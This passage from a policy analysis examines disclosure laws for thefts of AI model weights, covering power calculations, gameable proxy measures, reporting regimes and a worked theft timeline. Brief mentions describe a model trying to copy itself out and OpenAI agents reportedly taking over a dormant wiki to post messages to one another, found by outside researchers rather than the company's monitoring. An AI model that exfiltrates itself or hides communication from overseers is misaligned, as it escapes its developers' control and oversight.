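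How long a proper test would take depends partly on how much the counts vary by chance. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution. CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts* recommends taking the square root of each count and treating the result as an ordinary bell-shaped measurement. The variance of the square root, a measure of its random spread, is close to 1/4 unless the count is very small. *A mathematical framework for raw counts of single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* (2020) applies the same property to gene data.

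Let m be the expected number of thefts in some period before the law, and rm the expected number in an equally long period after it, so that r is 0.5 if the law halves thefts. The difference between the square roots of the two observed counts has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.71.

Two conventions set how large the difference must be. A 5% significance level means that a law with no effect would pass the test only 5% of the time, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard deviations. Power of 80% means that a real effect of the assumed size would pass 80% of the time, which adds another 0.84. The total is 2.80, so

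√m − √(rm) = 2.80 × √(1/2).

Squaring both sides and solving for m gives

m = 3.92/(1 − √r)².

To detect a halving in the rate of theft, 1 − √0.5 is 0.293, its square is 0.0858, and m is about 46. At 0.4 thefts a year, 46 thefts would take roughly 114 years, so the comparison would need 114 years of data from before the law and another 114 years under it.

The 6.1% fall in identity theft that Romanosky and colleagues found would be far harder to detect. Here 1 − √0.939 is 0.031, so m is about 4,100 thefts. The table also includes a 24% fall, the top of the plausible range for personal-data breaches, and gives results for an assumed risk five times higher.

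| True fall in thefts | Expected thefts needed before the law | Years on each side, 5% risk per developer | Years on each side, 25% risk per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | 4,100 | 10,200 | 2,000 |
| 24% | 240 | 600 | 120 |
| 50% | 46 | 114 | 23 |
| 75% | 16 | 39 | 8 |

A 25% risk would mean two thefts a year. No theft had been publicly documented by December 2025, so a rate that high is unlikely unless nearly all thefts stayed hidden. Even at that rate, detecting the effect of a law that halved thefts would take 23 years of data from before the law and 23 years from after it.

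These figures rest on favourable assumptions. If only a quarter of thefts became known, the 114 years would become about 460. If the law changed that share, as happened with personal data, it would also distort the count. One campaign can hit several developers at once, which makes yearly totals vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Minitab's *Interpret the key results for Power and Sample Size* gives 90% as the power that statisticians usually consider adequate, and reaching it would lengthen the 114 years to about 153.

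### Measures that could stand in for theft counts

Researchers would have to measure something more common than theft. Each candidate below is easier to count, but a developer could improve on any of them without making its weights harder to steal.

| Measure | How a developer could game it | How closely it tracks theft |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attack exercises | Hire weak testers, put some systems off limits, warn staff | Closely for criminals and insiders, loosely for states |
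| Time to detection | Date the start of an intrusion late | Moderately, since intrusions nobody finds are missing |
| Near misses | Classify them as routine events | Poorly, since more reports can mean more attacks or better monitoring |
| Audit findings | Promise little, narrow the auditor's scope | Only as well as the audited promises do |
| Meeting a stated security level | Choose a low level or word it vaguely | Well if outsiders set and test the level |
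| Security staffing | Retitle jobs, advertise posts and never fill them | Weakly |

Attack exercises, in which hired testers try to copy the weights or a dummy file, come closest to measuring theft itself. A regulator can also order as many as it likes, which solves the problem of small numbers. If testers succeeded half the time before a law and a quarter of the time afterward, the standard formula for comparing two percentages would require about 55 exercises in each period, or seven per developer, which could be done in a year instead of 114. Repeated tests of the same company aren't fully independent, so the real number would be higher. The testers could plausibly imitate a crime syndicate, but not the top-priority state operations that RAND describes.

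Developers might run fewer exercises if they had to report failures. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments generally. If companies have to report only on the assessments they conduct, and there is no minimum standard for those assessments, they gain by skipping them or doing them carelessly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies pool anonymous reports so that no company suffers for assessing its risks thoroughly.

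Time to detection is measured from the date of an intrusion to the date of its discovery, and the developer usually supplies both dates. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped an intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. Time to detection would therefore differ depending on which company's records were used.

The date problem came up again when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated the incident for OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. An honest, competent audit with limits like these could still miss the most important failures.

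Near misses would accumulate faster than thefts. If there were 20 reportable attempts for every theft, the eight developers would have eight a year between them, and researchers could detect a halving of that rate in about six years. But better security may stop more attempts without reducing their number, so near misses could rise while thefts fall. Researchers would learn more from how far each intruder got than from the number of intruders.

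Stated security levels are a less firm measure than they sound, because at present developers choose their own. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory writes a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of thieves it intends to stop. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the goal must cover at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. California binds a developer to the security practices it has published. Promising more security can therefore make it easier for a company to fall short.

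Outsiders also struggle to check such promises. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level of hacking risk. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

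Staffing is the easiest measure to observe, since researchers can collect job advertisements without the developer's help, as Bana and colleagues did. It is also the least direct indicator of theft, since more investment doesn't always bring better security. The British banks Anderson studied spent more on security equipment than their American counterparts and had worse security.

### What will exist, and what existed by December 2026

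Regulators will start publishing some relevant data in 2027. Little of it will describe thefts of weights.

| Source | First due | What outsiders will see |
|---|---|---|
| California incident summary | January 1, 2027 | Anonymous totals |
| Illinois register of large developers | During 2027 | Names of companies that have filed |
| New York incident summary | January 1, 2028 | Anonymous totals and suggested changes to the law |
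| Illinois audits | During 2028 | A summary and a redacted report for each developer |
| Illinois incident summary | January 1, 2029 | Anonymous totals |
| EU incident reports | Already arriving | No regular publication; officials confirm some filings to the press |

The Illinois audits are the most promising source of evidence. Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 1, 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result, and must state whether the developer substantially complied with its framework or materially departed from it. The developer must publish the redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. Eight developers would produce eight reports a year, and by 2030 a reader could see whether each company's security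 findings had improved, unless those findings were redacted.

The incident summaries will be much less useful. California's will include a theft of weights only if it led to death or injury, and the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If California's first summary lists no thefts, readers will not be able to tell whether none occurred, whether some occurred but hurt nobody, or whether somebody failed to report one.

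California may collect better data later. On November 18, 2026, the state released recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations were not yet law. Governor Newsom had also ordered agencies to speed up two new laws, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors.

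By then, European officials had received reports on some incidents but not all. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). It also filed a report on agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, had found the wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* in September.

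In late November the Commission, the regulator with the widest powers, was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). According to TNW, the AI Act's reporting duty applies only once a model is on the market. A thief would probably prefer a developer's newest, unreleased model, and its theft could be missing from the European figures.

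### Deciding without a measured effect

Suppose a law halves the expected number of thefts, from four in the ten years before it to two in the ten years after, and researchers compare the two periods. Their chance of a statistically significant result is about 13% by the square-root method and near 5% by an exact calculation, which is more reliable for such small numbers. They would almost certainly report no significant effect, and opponents of the law would cite that result.

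Such a finding would be accurate for the study but would provide almost no evidence about the law's effect. Several years with few or no known breaches would be equally weak evidence that the law worked.

Legislators can still ask how large an effect would justify the cost. At the earlier hypothetical loss of $10 billion per theft, including harm to the public, 0.4 thefts a year would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year. If a disclosure duty cost each of the eight developers $5 million a year, or $40 million in total, it would need to prevent 1% of thefts to cover its cost. In the spending example, disclosure cut the chance of theft by 1.2%, which would save $48 million a year, or by 0.3% if only a quarter of thefts were reported, which would save $12 million. The $40 million duty would therefore be worth having in the first case but not the second, while a duty that cost each developer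 $1 million a year would be worth having in both.

Nobody could confirm a 1% effect with data, so the decision depends on what the duty costs, how much harm a theft does, and a judgment about whether the mechanism works. The harm matters most and is the least certain. If a theft cost $1 billion in total, the cheaper duty would have to prevent 2% of thefts to justify its cost, and the more expensive one 10%.

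*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching policies that don't work and waiting leaves people exposed. The report presents California's law partly as a way to generate the missing evidence. That argument is weaker for model weights, because a law that exempts harmless thefts from disclosure produces almost no information about theft.

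Wrongly rejecting a useful reporting duty could also be harder to undo than adopting a useless one. A legislature can repeal a law, even if agencies and law firms may grow attached to it, but nobody can recall stolen weights. This is a reason to try a cheap duty before its effect is known, but not to keep it regardless of results. A legislature could fund the attack exercises before the law takes effect, to get a baseline, and decide in advance what it would do if testers still succeeded as often three years later. A fall in their success rate wouldn't prove that the law had caused it, since customers and investors may also have demanded better security. If the rate didn't fall, that would be strong evidence that disclosure was not enough.

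## Choosing the terms of a disclosure law

A legislature that wants to try a disclosure duty must decide what developers have to report, to whom and how fast, and how to treat those that report. These details seem to matter, since Kesari found that identity theft fell more where breach laws required notice to a regulator. Thefts of weights are too rare to show which terms would work for AI, so the best guides are older reporting rules for pilots, polluters, defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

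### Which events to report

A law can require a report only after an injury, as the three state AI laws do. It can require one whenever someone gets unauthorized access to weights, as the FRONTIER Act would, or it can also cover failed attempts and near misses, as Moran's bill would. Requiring reports only after an injury keeps them few and serious, but Arnold and Llerena point out that officials then mostly learn what they and the public would know anyway.

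Many personal-data laws don't require a company to give notice of a breach that carries little risk of harm. The legal scholar Thaw argues in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* that any such exception should presume that the company must notify. Under such a rule for weights, a developer would have to report an intrusion unless it could show that no usable copy had left its systems. A developer whose logs had expired couldn't show this and would have to report.

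Exemptions also influence what companies buy, as the exemption for encrypted data did. For *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), Thaw interviewed a security chief at a large healthcare organization whose policy had become "If it moves, encrypt it." An AI law could create the same incentive by exempting thefts of weights that the thief can't decrypt. The exemption would have to be narrow, because a server has to decrypt weights to run the model, and a thief who copies them from the server's memory needs no key.

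If eight AI developers each reported once a month under a broad trigger, officials would receive 96 reports a year, which a small office could read closely. The usual objection to a broad trigger, that officials would receive too many reports to handle, has force against the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 federal law covering industries such as energy, water and healthcare. According to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026), the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover 316,244 organizations. If each reported one incident every ten years, officials would receive about 87 reports a day. Companies also warned that the rule would produce a large number of trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

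### Who receives the report

The best-known confidential system is in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but only United's pilots had heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a program for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and sends out warnings. The FAA can't use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

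Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than a million reports, so the design clearly gets people to report. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because aircraft, training and traffic control improved over the same decades. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites research crediting shared databases with much of the gain in airline safety. But it is referring to public records such as those of the National Transportation Safety Board, whose specialists investigate each accident, and it notes that AI incident databases have no such investigators.

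*Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, arguing that when airlines, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. The FRONTIER Act would combine two of these roles, because the Under Secretary who receives the reports would also write the rules and license the auditors. Giving the reports to a separate office would make developers less wary of reporting, but the regulator would learn less about the companies it oversees.

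Aviation's confidential reporting system would probably work less well for weights. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but with only eight developers, the other seven could often guess which one had reported. Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to prevent the next crash than developers have to prevent the next theft, because much of the harm from stolen weights falls on strangers.

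State agencies would be less suited to receiving breach disclosures. Arnold and Llerena think these agencies often lack the expertise and authority for national security matters, and they criticize state laws that limit what agencies can share about companies' internal use of models.

### Publicity or confidentiality

The US Toxic Release Inventory relies on publicity. Since the late 1980s, large industrial plants have had to estimate their annual releases of each listed chemical, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures by plant. Newspapers and campaigners soon ranked the worst polluters, and investors reacted too, as described earlier. By the agency's count, releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

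The decline in reported releases overstates the effect of publicity because clean air rules tightened in the same years and plants estimated their own releases. Plants also had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. The economist Lori Bennear estimated that plants dropping below that threshold could explain up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts.

For weights, the closest equivalent to a plant's yearly figure would be a yearly test result for each developer, such as whether outside testers managed to copy a dummy file. The regulator could publish it after the developer had fixed the weakness.

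Announcing an actual theft is riskier, because an intruder who learns that the developer has noticed can hide or move faster, and other thieves learn that a way in exists. Companies are also less likely to report breaches if the reports become public. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* found that fewer than 0.05% of US companies notified a breach over eight years, although 88% of companies in a British survey said they had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap between thefts and notifications, because they cover different countries and kinds of incident, but the study identifies reputational damage as a major reason companies don't comply.

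Confidential reports avoid these problems and can still warn other developers, but they remove the pressure that customers and investors would apply. They also protect officials who do nothing. Arnold and Llerena note that publicity helped the discussion of the Hugging Face break-in, because outside experts quickly asked questions that OpenAI's summary had left open.

A law could get much of both by delaying publicity. The developer could report to the government in confidence at once, and the government could name it publicly several months later, after the developer and its competitors had fixed the vulnerability. Verstraete and Zarsky reason that embarrassment deters even when it comes late, so the delay would weaken deterrence only slightly. Repeated extensions would weaken it more, so the law should set a final date for naming the developer and require officials to give a written reason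 for any extension before then.

### When the clock starts

Defense contractors have had a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches for about a decade. A contractor that discovers an intrusion affecting sensitive military information must report it to the Department of Defense by that deadline, keep copies of the affected machines for 90 days and hand over any malicious software it isolates. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule reduced thefts. The government evidently thinks it useful, since coming rules will require 72-hour reporting from other federal contractors (Starks 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

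Companies can usually confirm an intrusion within three days but seldom understand it by then, so a law that demands a full account at that point will get vague filings like those companies have sent to the SEC. Where a fast report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and a thorough report after the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists what to ask for at each stage as an open question. For weights, the first notice should probably include the suspected method of entry, even if it is a guess, because other developers can act on that immediately.

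When the reporting clock starts matters as much as how many hours it allows. If it starts only when the developer knows of a theft, a developer that avoids looking never starts it. CIRCIA and the FRONTIER Act use reasonable belief, which prevents a company from waiting for proof but still rewards weak monitoring. Trahan's revisions would add constructive knowledge, under which a developer can be penalized for not reporting a theft it should have noticed. But a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court will think it should have noticed.

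A drafter can reduce that vagueness by listing the required precautions. The law could require developers to examine serious alarms within two days and keep security logs for two years, which would cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion of 393 days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly recommends that developers keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators. A developer would then be responsible for what its required logs and alarms showed. It might respond by setting fewer alarms, so an auditor would also have to check the alarm settings.

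### Penalties and protection for those who report

A fixed fine is too small for a large developer. Under Laube and Böhme's formula, if reporting a theft costs $30 million and the fine for hiding it is $1 million, reporting is cheaper only when auditors check at least 97% of the companies that report nothing. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $200 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, and the required audit rate would fall to 13%, or about one of eight developers a year. If audits found only half of all hidden thefts, the office would need to audit two of eight.

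Penalties for the breach itself may reduce later breaches, or they may lead companies to hide them. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) studied breaches from 2005 to 2016 and found that policies that made a breach more expensive reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. But researchers can count only the breaches that come to light, so the same pattern would appear if companies became better at hiding them. Heavier penalties therefore increase the need for audits that make companies disclose breaches.

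The alternative is to limit how a report can be used against the company that files it. A defense contractor's report does not by itself count as evidence that its security was inadequate, though the department can use it alongside other evidence. CIRCIA goes further and bars regulators from basing an enforcement action on the report alone, as Moran's bill would. Under CIRCIA, if a company doesn't report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, can subpoena the information, and prosecutors and regulators may then use the answers. An AI law could easily copy this approach, which gives a developer a reason to report before anyone asks.

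Developers that warn one another directly need protection too. A 2015 federal law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and in November 2026 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If the law lapsed, lawyers would have one more reason to advise developers against sharing warnings.

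None of these protections should cover the underlying facts. If reporting a fact made it unusable as evidence, a careless developer could escape liability by filing quickly.

### What officials do with reports

A breach report prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, a point that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* makes about AI incident data generally, citing earlier research. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section requires the Under Secretary to review each developer's report but not to warn other developers. A drafter could set deadlines for officials as well as developers, perhaps one day to warn other developers and two months to explain the breach.

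One possible model for the reports is the form that CISA released on November 9, 2026. It asks whether an incident involved malicious software, deception of staff, hacking or an insider, and uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, CISA hopes the form will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look separate. An AI office would have few weight thefts to compare with one another, so it would gain more from comparing each one with intrusions in other industries.

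The office would need people who can do this, and CISA itself was still filling hundreds of critical vacancies in September (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The office would also be a target because it would hold descriptions of how thieves had beaten several developers' defenses, so the FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff with a specific need.

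CIRCIA also shows how long a reporting duty can take to come into force. Congress passed it in March 2022 and left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. CISA held more public meetings in June 2026, which *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) examined for hints of the final text. The rule went to the White House on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino. More than four and a half years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, so there are no results to learn from. An AI law would avoid some of this delay if it set the trigger, deadline and penalty and left officials to refine the form.

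### Disclosure, standards or both

Hydari and colleagues, following Telang, distinguish disclosure laws, which impose consequences after a breach, from security standards, which require precautions before one. Because the theft of weights is permanent, acting beforehand has an obvious advantage. In the earlier spending example, a standard that made a developer spend the socially best $49.5 million on security instead of $15.3 million would reduce expected harm by about $108 million, at an extra cost of $34 million. The disclosure duty reduced it by about $2 million. The calculation assumes that regulators know which measures to require and can check that developers take them, which is where standards usually fail.

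Thaw's 2014 article tests whether breach disclosure laws and required security programs work better together. He used 2,107 publicly known US breaches from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 were in healthcare and finance, where federal rules required security programs before most states passed breach laws. Other organizations had only the breach laws. From about mid-2008, when he assumes everyone knew of the duty to notify, the number of breaches per month fell by about 0.15 each month in healthcare and finance and by 0.59 elsewhere.

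Thaw considers the slower fall a good sign because he thinks regulated organizations had already made many improvements and had fewer left to make. In The Regulatory Review's *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation* (2013), he concludes that the combination prevents more breaches than either approach alone. But the data would look much the same if the federal rules had achieved little and these industries had responded less to the breach laws, so the study supports the combination only for readers who already accept its assumptions. The fall in healthcare and finance was also too small to distinguish statistically from no change.

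Grindal's *What Work?* compares reported breaches before and after four sets of security rules or enforcement actions. Three had no visible effect, including a Massachusetts law that required security programs. The fourth, New York's rules for financial companies, was followed by about 27 fewer reported breaches in the next year. Those rules require specific controls, a yearly certification, and a report to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of an incident. One success in four could be luck, and Grindal warns against generalizing from it.

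Defense contracting shows the risk of letting companies vouch for their own security. Contractors had to meet a federal security standard as well as the 72-hour rule, but the Defense Department mostly took their word that they met the standard. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't applying the required controls consistently. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a program that includes outside assessments.

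The evidence is thin, but standards, audits and reporting complement each other. Standards make up for weak incentives, audits show whether developers follow the standards, and reports of thefts show which requirements failed. Thaw argues on similar grounds that disclosure should always be part of a wider security regime. Standards alone would still protect weights better than reporting alone, though they would go out of date as thieves changed methods.

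The FRONTIER Act contains parts of this design. It would require large developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether their frameworks are adequate. Such requirements are hard to pass. According to CSIS, California added a mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept its audits.

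### Cost, conflicting rules and slower development

Companies object to paying for reports that nobody uses, and a broad law can indeed cost far more than the losses it prevents. If a law covers eight developers, reporting is cheap, and most of the cost comes from monitoring and audits that a careful developer would largely buy anyway.

The complaint that reporting rules conflict is better founded. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A publicly traded AI developer that lost its weights could owe reports to the Department of Commerce, the European AI Office and the SEC. CIRCIA lets a company skip a report if it has already sent a substantially similar one to another federal agency that shares information with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross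 said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

The Trump administration wants one national law that overrides the states' AI laws, while CSIS sees the states as useful places to try out rules. For weight theft, overriding the states' incident rules would lose almost nothing, because they don't cover thefts that have hurt nobody, but overriding Illinois's audits without replacing them would be a real loss.

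Standards also slow research, since researchers lose time when they need permission to access the weights. A rule that binds every US developer doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but it doesn't bind Chinese developers. Whether the United States loses its lead as a result depends on how much the delay sets it back compared with a theft, which would give a competitor the finished model. Exempting small companies eases the burden on newcomers but leaves a young company with a strong model as the easiest target.

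### One theft, from first suspicion to shared lessons

In the earlier example, an intruder copied a model's weights on March 1, 2027 and the developer found out a month later. This time, the same theft happens under a well-drafted law. The developer must examine serious alarms within two days, keep logs for two years and report any unauthorized access to weights within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. Reports go to a confidential federal office, which must warn other developers within a day.

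| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule at work |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | An intruder with a supplier's stolen login starts copying the weights | Logs record the traffic |
| Wednesday, March 3 | An alarm flags unusual traffic from a server that holds the weights | Two days to examine it |
| Friday, March 5, 10 a.m. | An analyst traces the traffic to the supplier's login, and the developer blocks it | The 72 hours begin |
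| Monday, March 8, 10 a.m. | The developer sends a one-page notice with the suspected way in | Deadline for the first notice |
| Tuesday, March 9 | The office warns the other developers and the supplier without naming the victim | One day to warn |
| Thursday, March 11 | A second developer finds the same supplier's login on its own systems and blocks it | Attempts are reportable |
| Thursday, March 18 | The logs show that the whole file had left by March 5 | The developer updates its notice |
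| Wednesday, April 7 | The developer files a full report with the cause | 30 days after the first notice |
| Friday, May 7 | Independent investigators send all developers their findings, and the office revises the security standard | 60 days after the first notice |
| Wednesday, September 8 | The office names the developer and publishes a short account | Six months after the first notice |

On March 5 the developer knows only that someone misused a login on a server that held the weights. If the law required proof of copying, the reporting period would not have started until March 18, and the second developer might not have been warned until after its own weights were stolen. The presumption in favor of reporting also means that the developer's lawyers don't have to spend that weekend arguing about whether to report.

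Other laws could disrupt the schedule. If the developer were publicly listed and judged the theft material on March 18, the SEC's rule would require it to file publicly by March 24, more than five months before the planned announcement, unless the Attorney General agreed to a delay. The drafter would have to write an exception into one of the two laws.

A thief who copied only 16 gigabytes a day would be harder to catch. The traffic might not set off an alarm, and the developer might not discover the intrusion until July. With two years of logs, it could still establish what data had left and how. If an alarm did go off and the developer blocked the login on March 5, the thief would get only about 80 gigabytes, or 4% of a two-terabyte model. In that case, the rule about examining alarms would have protected the weights before the duty to report began.

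In the faster theft shown in the table, the first developer's weights are stolen and cannot be recovered. The law helps the second developer, where the intruder had a working login until two days after the warning.
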